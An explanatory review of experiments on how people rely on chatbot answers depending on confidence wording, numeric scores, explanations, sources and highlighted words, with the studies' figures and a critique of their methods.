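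In the calibrated version, every right answer had a strengthener and every wrong one had a hedge. In the first 20 rounds, participants relied on 94% of the answers with strengtheners and 7% of those with hedges. In later rounds, these figures were 99% and about 1%. Across all rounds, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. People can evidently use a chatbot's wording very well when it is completely reliable, but no real chatbot's wording is that reliable.

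In the first 20 rounds, the overconfident version gave five wrong answers with strengtheners, such as "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville", and the underconfident version gave five right answers with needless hedges. For the last 30 rounds, Marvin's wording was perfectly reliable in both versions.

The table compares the participants' accuracy with that of an imaginary player who always relies on strengtheners and always looks up hedged answers.

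| Version | Rounds | Participants' accuracy (%) | Accuracy from always following the wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | All 50 | 97 | 100 |
| Overconfident | First 20 | 76 | 75 |
| Overconfident | Last 30 | 86 | 100 |
| Underconfident | First 20 | 66 | 75 |
| Underconfident | Last 30 | 98 | 100 |

During the first 20 rounds of the overconfident version, participants relied on 73% of the confident wrong answers. Of all answers with strengtheners, 66% were right and participants relied on 81%, which implies that they relied on about 85% of the right ones. Participants grew somewhat wary, but this did not raise their accuracy. Compared with the imaginary player, who never became suspicious, each participant avoided between one and two errors but also passed up between one and two correct answers, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

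The greater harm came in the last 30 rounds. Participants who followed the wording would have made no mistakes, but an accuracy of 86% means about four wrong decisions each. The group that had seen needless hedges averaged fewer than one per person.

Needless hedges were more harmful than confident errors while they lasted, but participants recovered almost completely afterwards. If they had wrongly looked up only the five correct answers that were hedged, their accuracy would have been 75%. It was 66%, so they made nearly two other wrong decisions each. One possible reason for the recovery is that a player who looks up a needlessly hedged answer only misses a point, while one who accepts a confident error loses a point, and people tend to feel losses more strongly than missed gains. Another is that answers with strengtheners were always right in the underconfident version, so participants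 could still depend on that wording. Participants in the overconfident version had seen five confident errors in 20 rounds, so they had reason to doubt strengtheners, and they had no sign that the errors had stopped.

Zhou and colleagues also report that overconfidence changed how participants read hedges. Every hedged answer was wrong in both the calibrated and overconfident versions, but participants relied on 9% of them in the overconfident version, which the researchers compare with 3% "in the control setting". They attribute this to participants no longer taking hedges at face value once strengtheners had proved misleading. Having seen confident answers turn out wrong, participants may have inferred that hedged ones could be right.

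The evidence that the overconfident version raised reliance on hedged answers from 3% to 9% is thin. In the researchers' control setting, which had no city names, participants relied on 9.5% of hedged openings, so 9% would be no increase. The 3% does match the calibrated version, where reliance on hedges fell from 7% to about 1%, and that version is the better comparison because its participants also had feedback. But each participant in the overconfident version saw only about 20 hedged answers, so the rise amounts to roughly one extra answer per person.

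### Bets on numeric confidence

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found a similar lasting effect with percentages instead of phrases. Participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and the AI's confidence in it. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the result. The researchers invented questions with no real answers because, when they tried real questions, participants looked up the answers to win more money.

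The game lasted 60 rounds. In ordinary rounds, the AI was right 70% of the time, with confidence of 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this calibrated, though by the stricter definition the scores were somewhat too low on average. The scores did separate right answers from wrong ones well. Someone who accepted every answer with a score of 45% or more and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of answers correctly.

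A control group of 39 people played only ordinary rounds. Another 30 people played ten ordinary rounds, then five in which the AI was wrong with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary ones. The control group bet 7 cents on average and judged 89% of answers correctly, while the group that saw confident errors bet 5 cents and judged 78% correctly. An analysis comparing people with their own earlier behaviour found that the errors lowered bets by 1.4 cents.

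The researchers also varied the number of confident errors across groups of 27 to 39 people. The next table shows average bets and the share of correct judgments up to round 40 and after it.

| Confident errors | Bet to round 40 (cents) | Bet after round 40 (cents) | Correct to round 40 (%) | Correct after round 40 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92 | 92 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87 | 88 |
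| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84 | 82 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86 | 90 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80 | 86 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72 | 84 |

After five confident errors, people's judgment recovered, and by the last 20 rounds they judged 90% of answers correctly, almost as many as the control group. However, their bets were still about 1.5 cents lower than the control group's. A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets. More than five errors did not reduce bets any further, but they made people even worse at judging which answers were right.

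Lower bets cost the participants money. Someone who is right 90% of the time earns about 4.2 cents per round by betting 5.3 cents, and would earn about 5.4 cents by betting 6.8, as the control group did. So this group lost money late in the game mostly because they bet cautiously, and only a little because their judgment was poorer. This may explain why the harm looks different in the two games. Someone who half trusts the AI in the betting game can bet a small amount and still judge the answer correctly, but in the Marvin game they must either rely on the answer or look it up, and lingering doubt leads to wrong decisions.

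The games also differ in how people responded when the assistant expressed low confidence in correct answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues showed 40 people five correct answers with confidence scores of 10% to 40%. These participants lowered their bets much less than the group shown five confident errors, but later earned almost as little, at 4.2 cents per round compared with 4.0 for that group and 5.2 for the control group. The near-complete recovery after needless hedges in the Marvin game may therefore not occur with numeric scores.

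Distrust also spread from one subject to another. When the confident errors were limited to either mathematics or trivia questions, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. A chatbot that is confidently wrong about arithmetic could similarly make people less willing to use its correct answers about history.

Lasting caution may be reasonable. Participants had just seen the AI make five confident errors in a row, and only the researchers knew that it would not do so again. The caution hurt participants because the AI had become reliable. The study cannot show how long such caution lasts in ordinary life, since sessions averaged less than seven minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that distrust may fade when days pass between uses.

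### Learning to correct a constant bias

More recent evidence shows that consistent overconfidence need not do lasting harm. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, along with an AI's claim about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that claim. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could do better than chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time, and participants saw the result after each of 50 rounds.

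In the overconfident version, right answers typically had a confidence of nearly 90% and wrong ones about 50%. Participants learned to correct for the overconfidence, accepting 62% of the wrong answers at the start and 19% by the end. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 87%, about the same final level as in the versions with standard scores (86%) and with scores that were too low (88%).

They could do so because the scores, though too high, still separated right answers from wrong ones. In the overconfident Marvin game, confident errors were worded like correct answers, so players could not tell them apart by the wording. The errors then stopped without notice, so what players learned in the early rounds was wrong for the later ones. People may thus be able to adjust to poor calibration, but only if the expressed confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.

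When Li and Steyvers reversed the confidence scores so that a high score meant the answer was probably wrong, average accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants were still below 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds.

This learning depended on immediate feedback, which chatbot users seldom get. Someone who asks for the capital of Vanuatu and is told Luganville may never discover the mistake. They would keep relying on confident errors, and would neither learn to judge the answers better nor become too suspicious of them.

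### Small groups, filtered results and a single clue

The first Marvin result, that people treat plain statements much like strengtheners, is fairly secure despite the small sample, because each of the 25 participants judged 106 openings and the gap between plain and hedged openings is very large. The results of the 50-round games are less secure, because each depends on how a single group of 25 learned. An average of 86% could mean that everyone became slightly less accurate, or that 19 people stayed at 98% while six stopped relying on the wording and guessed. In the second case, most users would come to no lasting harm.

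Zhou and colleagues also excluded the bottom 20% of participants by performance (five people in a group of 25) to remove those who were not playing seriously. Some may have been careless, but others may have been trying and failing to work out what Marvin's wording meant, and misleading confidence harms these people most. Fewer than 15% of participants failed to learn in each of Li and Steyvers's versions with a constant bias, so a 20% filter could have removed all of them. The 97% in the calibrated game is therefore probably too high for people in general. The filter may also have hidden some of the harm in the overconfident game, where the weakest players had more to lose.

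The stakes were low too. Participants knew that their score did not affect their pay, and a wrong capital city has no consequences.

The researchers designed the Marvin game so that the wording was the only useful clue. They chose capitals that participants were unlikely to know, and Marvin gave no reasons or sources. This isolates the effect of the wording but probably makes it look stronger than it is in a real conversation, where people also notice whether an explanation makes sense.

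Even in the same kind of game, people's responses to a phrase depend on other features of the exchange. *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 50 people in each experiment, again showed participants only the opening words. People relied on hedged openings for 14.6% of college mathematics questions but only 7.3% of law questions, and a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by about 3 points. Participants also relied on moderately confident phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" about 5 points less often when the assistant's other answers had strengtheners than when they had hedges.

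## Low, medium and high confidence wording, and the length of the answer

In the Marvin game, participants had only a short phrase to judge by. Most chatbots surround such a phrase with a paragraph of explanation, and readers may judge the answer by the explanation instead. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. They also used the model's probabilities to measure its internal confidence, so they could compare it with what readers believed about each answer.

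The 301 participants each judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, older models from OpenAI and Google, had answered four-option exam questions on subjects such as physics and world history. GPT-4o mini, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, had answered trivia questions in a few words. The wrong answers were the models' own mistakes. To get enough wrong answers, the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high. As a result, the models were right less often than usual. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions and PaLM 2 on 50%.

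For the exam questions, internal confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen letter, relative to the other three. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". Participants read the question and the response, without seeing the model's internal confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

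### Expected calibration error and AUC

The researchers measured calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sorted answers into bins by confidence, found the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

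They measured discrimination with the area under the curve, or AUC. This takes every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence:

AUC = pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence / all right–wrong pairs

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong perfectly.

Suppose a reader rates three right answers at 95%, 85% and 65%, and three wrong ones at 90%, 70% and 55%. With bins 25 points wide, the top bin holds 95%, 90% and 85%. These average 90%, but two of the three answers are right, so the gap is 23.3 points. The next bin holds 70%, 65% and 55%, which average 63.3%, and one of the three answers is right, so the gap is 30 points. The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 26.7 points or 0.27. There are nine ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer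 has the higher rating in six of them, so the AUC is 0.67.

If this reader lowered every rating by 25 points, the ECE would fall to 0.03, but the AUC would still be 0.67 because the ratings would keep the same order. General distrust can therefore correct an overconfident reader's calibration, but to be selectively cautious, the reader has to get better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

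### Readers of ordinary explanations

In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the models' default explanations. For all three models, the AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60 for readers' confidence and between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Given one right and one wrong answer, a typical reader would be more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, while the model's internal confidence would be higher for the right one about 75% of the time. The explanations gave readers little of the information that the models' probabilities contained about which answers were wrong.

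Readers' calibration depended more on the kind of question. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.29 for PaLM 2, well above the models' 0.10 and 0.15. On trivia, readers' ECE was only slightly higher than the model's (0.17 against 0.14), and GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident. Knowing the subject, or thinking they did, hardly helped readers. Participants who expected to score above 50% on a topic judged GPT-3.5's answers with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

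### Nine styles of response

Another 179 people read responses in nine styles, one for each combination of three confidence levels and three lengths. The researchers rotated the styles so that each question appeared about equally often in each.

| Length | Low confidence | Medium confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening only (about 9 words) | "I am not sure", then the chosen answer | "I am somewhat sure", then the chosen answer | "I am sure", then the chosen answer |
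| Short (24 to 34 words) | Similar opening and a brief reason | Similar opening and a brief reason | Similar opening and a brief reason |
| Long (64 to 115 words) | Similar opening and a full explanation | Similar opening and a full explanation | Similar opening and a full explanation |

Readers were more confident in answers with medium-confidence wording than in those with low, and more confident still with high. The evidence for both increases was very strong for all three models. Graded wording can therefore change readers' confidence gradually, as the milder phrases did in the Marvin game.

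Readers also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the opening alone, but the extra text did not help them spot errors. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the opening alone, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy. If so, a chatbot that hedges and then writes four more sentences may undo some of the hedge's effect.

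Both AUCs are slightly lower than with default explanations, probably because the wording was unrelated to correctness and readers relied on it anyway. Random hedges did produce selective caution in the medical search experiment, but participants there could search the web, while the researchers told the trivia participants not to look anything up.

The low-confidence styles also changed more than the degree of doubt. The researchers prompted each model to explain why it was unsure of its answer, and the responses sometimes included arguments against correct answers. On a question about what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen velocity, option A. Its short low-confidence response said that the carts might have different velocities and gave D as the correct answer. A reader who lost confidence after reading this was reacting to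 a bad argument as well as to "I am not sure", so only the nine-word responses isolate the effect of the wording.

### Matching the wording to internal confidence

The researchers next asked what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence, p. Their rule uses two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂:

- low-confidence wording if p ≤ θ₁
- medium-confidence wording if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- high-confidence wording if p > θ₂

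For GPT-3.5, the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with an internal confidence of 0.60 would begin "I am not sure", and one with 0.70 would begin "I am somewhat sure".

No participant used a chatbot that followed this rule. The researchers simulated one by keeping only the existing ratings where the wording happened to match what the rule would have chosen, which should be about a third of them.

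| Model | Measure | Model's internal confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matched wording improved both measures for every model, lowering ECE and raising AUC. It narrowed the discrimination gap by about half or more for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and by about a third for PaLM 2.

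These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings they used to measure the gains. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, ECE was 0.203 and AUC was 0.649. Both are still better than with default explanations, but the improvement is only a little over half as large.

Length may account for some of the better calibration. Two thirds of the styled responses were short or had no explanation, and shorter responses made readers less confident, which improves calibration when readers start out overconfident. An additional experiment with 81 people reduces this concern. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrite their default explanations to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and did not vary the length. The AUC with matched wording was 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2.

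A live test might give better or worse results than the simulation. Participants in the simulation had seen wording that was mostly unrelated to the model's confidence, so they had no reason to learn to rely on it. Users of a chatbot that followed the rule might come to trust its wording more, if they sometimes found out which answers were right.

### Doubting an answer without having a better one

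On the exam questions, participants also gave their own answer after rating the model's. They accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. Those who saw GPT-3.5's answers were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-3.5 itself, and those who saw PaLM 2's answers were right 45% of the time, compared with 47% for PaLM 2. Matched wording did not raise participants' accuracy, although it had improved their judgment of which answers were likely to be wrong.

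Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful but seldom knew a better one. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right 39% of the time. They must therefore have replaced about 54% of the wrong answers they rejected with right ones (33 out of 61), which is much better than guessing among the three remaining options. But they also replaced every right answer they rejected with a wrong one. At that rate, rejecting answers improves accuracy only if more than about 65% of the rejected answers are wrong, and only 61% were.

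This limits how much a hedge can help someone who has no way to check the answer. It could still help a person who can look answers up or ask an expert, by showing them which ones to check. The experiment did not let participants do either.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Readers also judge answers by features that aren't meant to express confidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, whose authors include Kim and Liao from the medical search experiment, examined three of them. In its second study, 308 people each answered eight two-option questions with the help of a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

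| Theta's response | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| With explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| With sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| With both | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw the answer alone. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

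Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, much as length raised confidence in the Steyvers experiments. When answers had no sources, participants rated explanations of wrong answers about as highly as those of right ones for how well they justified the answer (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). Explanations also made participants less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was right, they would have asked one about 71% of the answers without explanations but only 28% of those with explanations.

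Sources had a more useful effect, raising acceptance of correct answers by 6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The links were real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every chatbot. Giving sources without the explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a further 8.7 points, but also reduced acceptance of correct ones by 6.5. By the break-even formula, a chatbot that already gives sources should drop its explanations only if more than about 43% of its answers are wrong.

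Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. ChatGPT produced the contradictions by chance, so the particular questions may explain some of this difference. A hedge might have prompted some of the participants who accepted the contradictory explanations to reread them, as may have happened with the Benadryl and Ocella answers in the medical search experiment.

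### Arguments on both sides

If one-sided explanations make answers more persuasive, a chatbot could also give reasons to doubt its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The 125 participants, in five groups of 25, were high-school graduates who could follow the explanations but were unlikely to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

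| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers judged correct (%) | Wrong answers judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| The model's reasoning in full | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7 | 46.9 |

Participants shown arguments on both sides accepted about 7 points more of the right answers and 7 points fewer of the wrong ones, which is the effect a hedge should have. These arguments resemble the long low-confidence style in the Steyvers experiments, but they also present the case for the answer.

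Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their numbers support this only weakly. Participants who saw the full reasoning accepted far more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. The main measure, "false trust", is the share of answers judged correct that were wrong. It was highest (47.3%) for people who saw only the answer and lowest (40.9%) for those who saw arguments on both sides, one point below the 41.9% for those who saw the full reasoning.

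The groups were also too small for a conclusive result. Each made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, which is larger than any difference in the right-hand column. Giving arguments for and against an answer is a promising way to express doubt, but a larger experiment would have to confirm the benefit.

### The meaning of "likely"

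The researchers in these experiments chose the confidence wording themselves or told the model which wording to use. A chatbot that chooses its own words may use them differently from its readers. In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, Kejriwal (2026) gives the example of a model using "likely" for a probability of 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%. He and two colleagues asked several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to put numbers on 17 such phrases in a range of sentences. Ballon reports in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough* that the models differed significantly from people on 13 of them. They agreed with people on phrases near the extremes, such as "almost certain", and disagreed most on the middle of the scale, where most hedges fall. GPT-4's numbers were sometimes further from people's than those of the older GPT-3.5.

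Newer models seem to interpret probability words more as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a probability for each of eleven expressions, and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them somewhat higher values. Their values for "likely" and "unlikely" were about 5 percentage points higher on average. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

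On average, people take "possible" to mean a 37% chance, but they are split between those who read it as almost no chance and those who read it as close to an even chance. No single threshold for using the word would work for both groups.

The effect of a mismatch depends on how the chatbot phrases its doubt. If it calls an answer "likely" to be right, meaning 80%, and readers take that to mean 65%, they will doubt the answer too much. Only 20% of such answers would be wrong, which is below the break-even rates of roughly 31% and 43% from the medical search data. If readers reacted to "likely" as they did to the hedges in that data, the word would make them miss more right answers than it helped them avoid wrong ones. Readers would be too reassured if the chatbot wrote that a mistake was "unlikely", because the models attach a higher probability to that word than people do. Petridis and colleagues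 point out the same danger when a medical assistant describes side effects as unlikely.

A model may also define a word differently from how it uses it. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer science questions using expressions of uncertainty. They then gave each expression a score, choosing the scores that best predicted which answers were correct.

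| Expression | Probability people attach to it (%) | Score fitted to GPT-4o's answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92 | 68 |
| Very likely | 85 | 36 |
| Likely | 66 | 0 |
| I think | 63 | 71 |

Duan and colleagues present the scores as the confidence GPT-4o expresses with each phrase, but the scores describe how well its answers turned out when it used the phrase. Some scores are probably unreliable, since they come from about 300 questions and a few mistakes can give a rare phrase an extreme score. If the order of the phrases is even roughly right, though, a reader would mistakenly trust GPT-4o's "very likely" more than its "I think".

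The same researchers tested how well GPT-4o's wording separated right from wrong answers when each expression was given the level of confidence people usually take it to mean. On a set of school mathematics problems the AUC was 0.41, so a reader who trusted the stronger phrases more would have done worse than one who ignored the wording. This was the worst result among eight combinations of model and question set. In the other seven, the wording helped somewhat when read this way.

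Readers could adjust to a chatbot whose "likely" always meant 80%, at least with feedback, as Li and Steyvers's participants adjusted to a constant bias, but they cannot adjust if the meaning changes from one topic to another. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found that models ranked their expressions somewhat consistently across tasks but struggled to keep the confidence levels behind them distinct.

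The rule that Steyvers and colleagues simulated avoids this problem, because software chooses the phrase from a measured probability and developers can check beforehand how readers understand it. But the chatbot has to process each question twice, once to find the answer and its probability and again to write the explanation. In Ballon's report, Kejriwal suggests that the chatbot could give a numerical range next to a word such as "likely", which is simpler for the reader.

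## Numeric confidence scores and highlighted words

A percentage is more precise than a word like "likely", but readers still have to guess where it came from and what to do about it. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of showing uncertainty in a chatbot's medical answers. They recruited 275 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks. The remaining 192 were in four randomly assigned groups of 48. One group saw no information about uncertainty, while the others saw one percentage for the whole answer, a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Each participant answered eight yes/no questions. The chatbot was wrong on four of them, the same four as in the medical search experiment by Kim and colleagues.

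### How the researchers produced each number

All four groups got the same answers, written by GPT-4o mini. For the single score, the researchers asked the model to rate its own answer from 0% to 100%, and participants saw the result as an uncertainty percentage.

To get the per-step scores, the researchers had the model split its response into a central claim and the arguments for or against it, then rate each part. They adjusted these ratings with a published method and showed them in a diagram of linked boxes.

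The word shading did not rely on the model's opinion of itself. A language model writes in small pieces, often parts of words, and calculates a probability for each piece. The researchers averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over each word:

word uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of the word's pieces)

If a word had three pieces with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, its uncertainty would be 29%. Darker red meant higher uncertainty. Participants could point at a word to see its exact value, or move a slider to shade only the words above a chosen level.

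These probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, not whether a claim is true. When either of two synonyms would fit, the model splits the probability between them, so each gets a low probability even if the fact is certain. Each probability also depends on the text before it. After a model writes that US regulators approved spironolactone for acne, which they never did, it may give a high probability to every word of the next sentence about that approval.

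### Acceptance with each display

The following percentages come from the researchers' fitted statistical models. A table in their paper has slightly different figures. For example, the share of wrong answers that users accepted when they saw no display is 47.2% in the table instead of 51.7%.

| Display | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct answers accepted (%) | Final answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
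| None | 51.7 | 82.7 | 65.7 |
| Single score | 55.1 | 76.6 | 61.7 |
| Score per step | 51.9 | 82.0 | 64.6 |
| Word shading | 57.3 | 88.6 | 64.8 |

None of the displays reduced acceptance of the planted errors. Word shading raised overall acceptance from 67.4% to 73.0%, the only significant difference in acceptance. Participants in every group accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones, and no display significantly changed that gap. Accuracy did not differ significantly either.

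Word shading had the opposite effect to general distrust, raising acceptance of right and wrong answers by almost the same amount. Half the answers were wrong, so the two changes cancelled out in overall accuracy. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot that was wrong 10% of the time, they would accept about 5.3 more correct answers and 0.6 more wrong ones per 100. Their accuracy would rise only because they trusted an accurate chatbot more, not because they got better at finding its mistakes.

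The single score seems to have made both results worse, though neither change is statistically reliable. Each group gave only 192 responses to wrong answers, so the 3.4-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points. A fall as large as the 15 points Kim and colleagues found with first-person hedges is therefore unlikely, but a small benefit is still possible.

### Fewer checks and less confidence

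Participants could check an answer by opening its links or using a Google search panel beside it. The per-step scores reduced link clicks from 55.7% to 31.8% and searches from 34.2% to 24.7%. (The researchers describe these as shares of answers, but one of their intervals for link clicks runs above 100%, so they may have counted clicks per 100 answers.) Neither of the other displays significantly reduced clicks or searches.

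Participants who saw per-step scores also reported basing their answer on the chatbot's more often, 74.3% of the time compared with 67.5% without a display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a check. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

Less checking is not necessarily worse. Participants in the per-step group searched on 33.9% of wrong answers and 15.7% of correct ones. The rate for wrong answers is close to the overall rate without a display, so most of the searches they skipped were probably on correct answers. Their accuracy was about the same as that of the group without a display. The diagram may have saved some effort, but it did not help those who searched find more of the errors.

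The single score and the per-step scores both made participants less confident in their own final answers. On a five-point scale, confidence averaged 4.25 without a display, 4.09 with the single score and 3.96 with the per-step scores. With word shading it averaged 4.16, which was not significantly lower than without a display. The drop in confidence may be an improvement, since participants without a display were very confident even though they got a third of the questions wrong.

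*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the AI's certainty also influenced people's confidence in their own decisions. Participants' confidence averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. Their confidence differed less between correct and incorrect advice, averaging about 5.8 and 5.7 respectively.

### Why realistic scores did not help

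In the medical search experiment, scores with real information about the answers did not reduce acceptance of errors more than random hedges did. Villavicencio and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the questions were hard, and models are often overconfident even when they are wrong. A model's own score may reassure the reader by signaling confidence in a wrong answer, whereas a hedge always signals doubt. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) illustrates this overconfidence with models whose confidence in four competing answers to the same question added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method.

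However, overconfidence does not explain the single-score result well, because most of the scores did flag the errors. The four wrong answers had these uncertainty scores:

| Wrong answer | Displayed uncertainty (%) |
|---|---|
| Dupilumab was not approved for asthma first | 87 |
| Benadryl does not contain more antihistamine than Rhinocort | 75 |
| Spironolactone is approved for acne | 55 |
| Deep vein thrombosis is a common side effect of Ocella | 42 |

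Three of the four correct answers had uncertainty scores of 52%, 21% and 7%. When each wrong answer is paired with each correct one, the wrong answer had the higher uncertainty in eleven of the twelve pairs, an AUC of 0.92. That is well above the 0.75 to 0.78 that Steyvers and colleagues measured for models' internal confidence. Someone who rejected every answer with more than 50% uncertainty would have made the right decision on five of these seven questions.

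The participants did not know the scores were this informative. As in the medical search experiment, they had no feedback, so they could not work out that 55% marked an error and 52% a correct answer. One wrote, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined", and others thought the scores did not always match the quality of the answers. The model's scores may also depend on how the question is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that switching between equivalent prompts changed confidence enough to move answers across a threshold.

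The wrong answers also contained fewer clues than those in the earlier experiment. GPT-4o mini's answers described thrombosis as "a frequently observed adverse effect" of Ocella, not just a serious one, and presented spironolactone's approval for acne as well deserved. A suspicious reader therefore found an explanation that supported the error. One clue remained in the sources listed for spironolactone, which included the title "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". Off-label means regulators have not approved the drug for that use.

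The displays also had less room to increase checking, because participants without a display said they had already used their own web searches for about half the answers, compared with 19.1% in the plain-answer group of the earlier experiment. Nearly all of them had a university degree, more than half used language models daily, and the search panel was always in view. Many wrote that they checked because they knew that AI makes mistakes. Participants without a display accepted 51.7% of the errors. On the same four questions, 35.3% of Kim and colleagues' participants gave the wrong answer without any chatbot. If the two samples are comparable, a warning that exactly cancelled the chatbot's influence would have lowered acceptance by only about 16 percentage points.

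Reassurance is a more plausible explanation for the word shading, because a false statement may contain no dark red. In the puzzle game studied by Poelitz and colleagues, the AI's token probabilities for its chosen pieces averaged 97%, but only 53% of its choices were right. Asking the model separately how likely each piece was gave much better calibrated figures, with an ECE of 0.15 instead of 0.44. If the medical answers had a similar pattern, participants would have seen mostly unshaded text and taken it as a sign of accuracy, though the researchers did not test this directly. Some participants found that the shading showed them where to check, while others called it "visual noise".

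### Red and green numbers in search answers

Highlighting based on the same kind of probability worked much better in an experiment on car shopping. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between two SUVs for a delivery business. The correct choice was the vehicle with more cargo space for its length.

Their first experiment tested the effect of unmarked errors. Ninety people made five choices each, using either a conventional search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. On the first four tasks, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the AI users took half as long. The last task included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, whose cargo space the model often reported with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that task, 93% of the search-engine users chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI users.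 The researchers noted that nobody who received a wrong answer asked again about a particular vehicle or measurement. The two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

In the second experiment, 120 people made three choices with a tool built on GPT-3, an older model that let the researchers see token probabilities. One group read plain text. For the other two groups, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if the probability of its number was 50% or less. For one of these groups, it also highlighted the other measurements in green. For a figure such as 47.2, the tool used the probability of "47". The researchers had tried schemes with more than two colours, but these worked less well.

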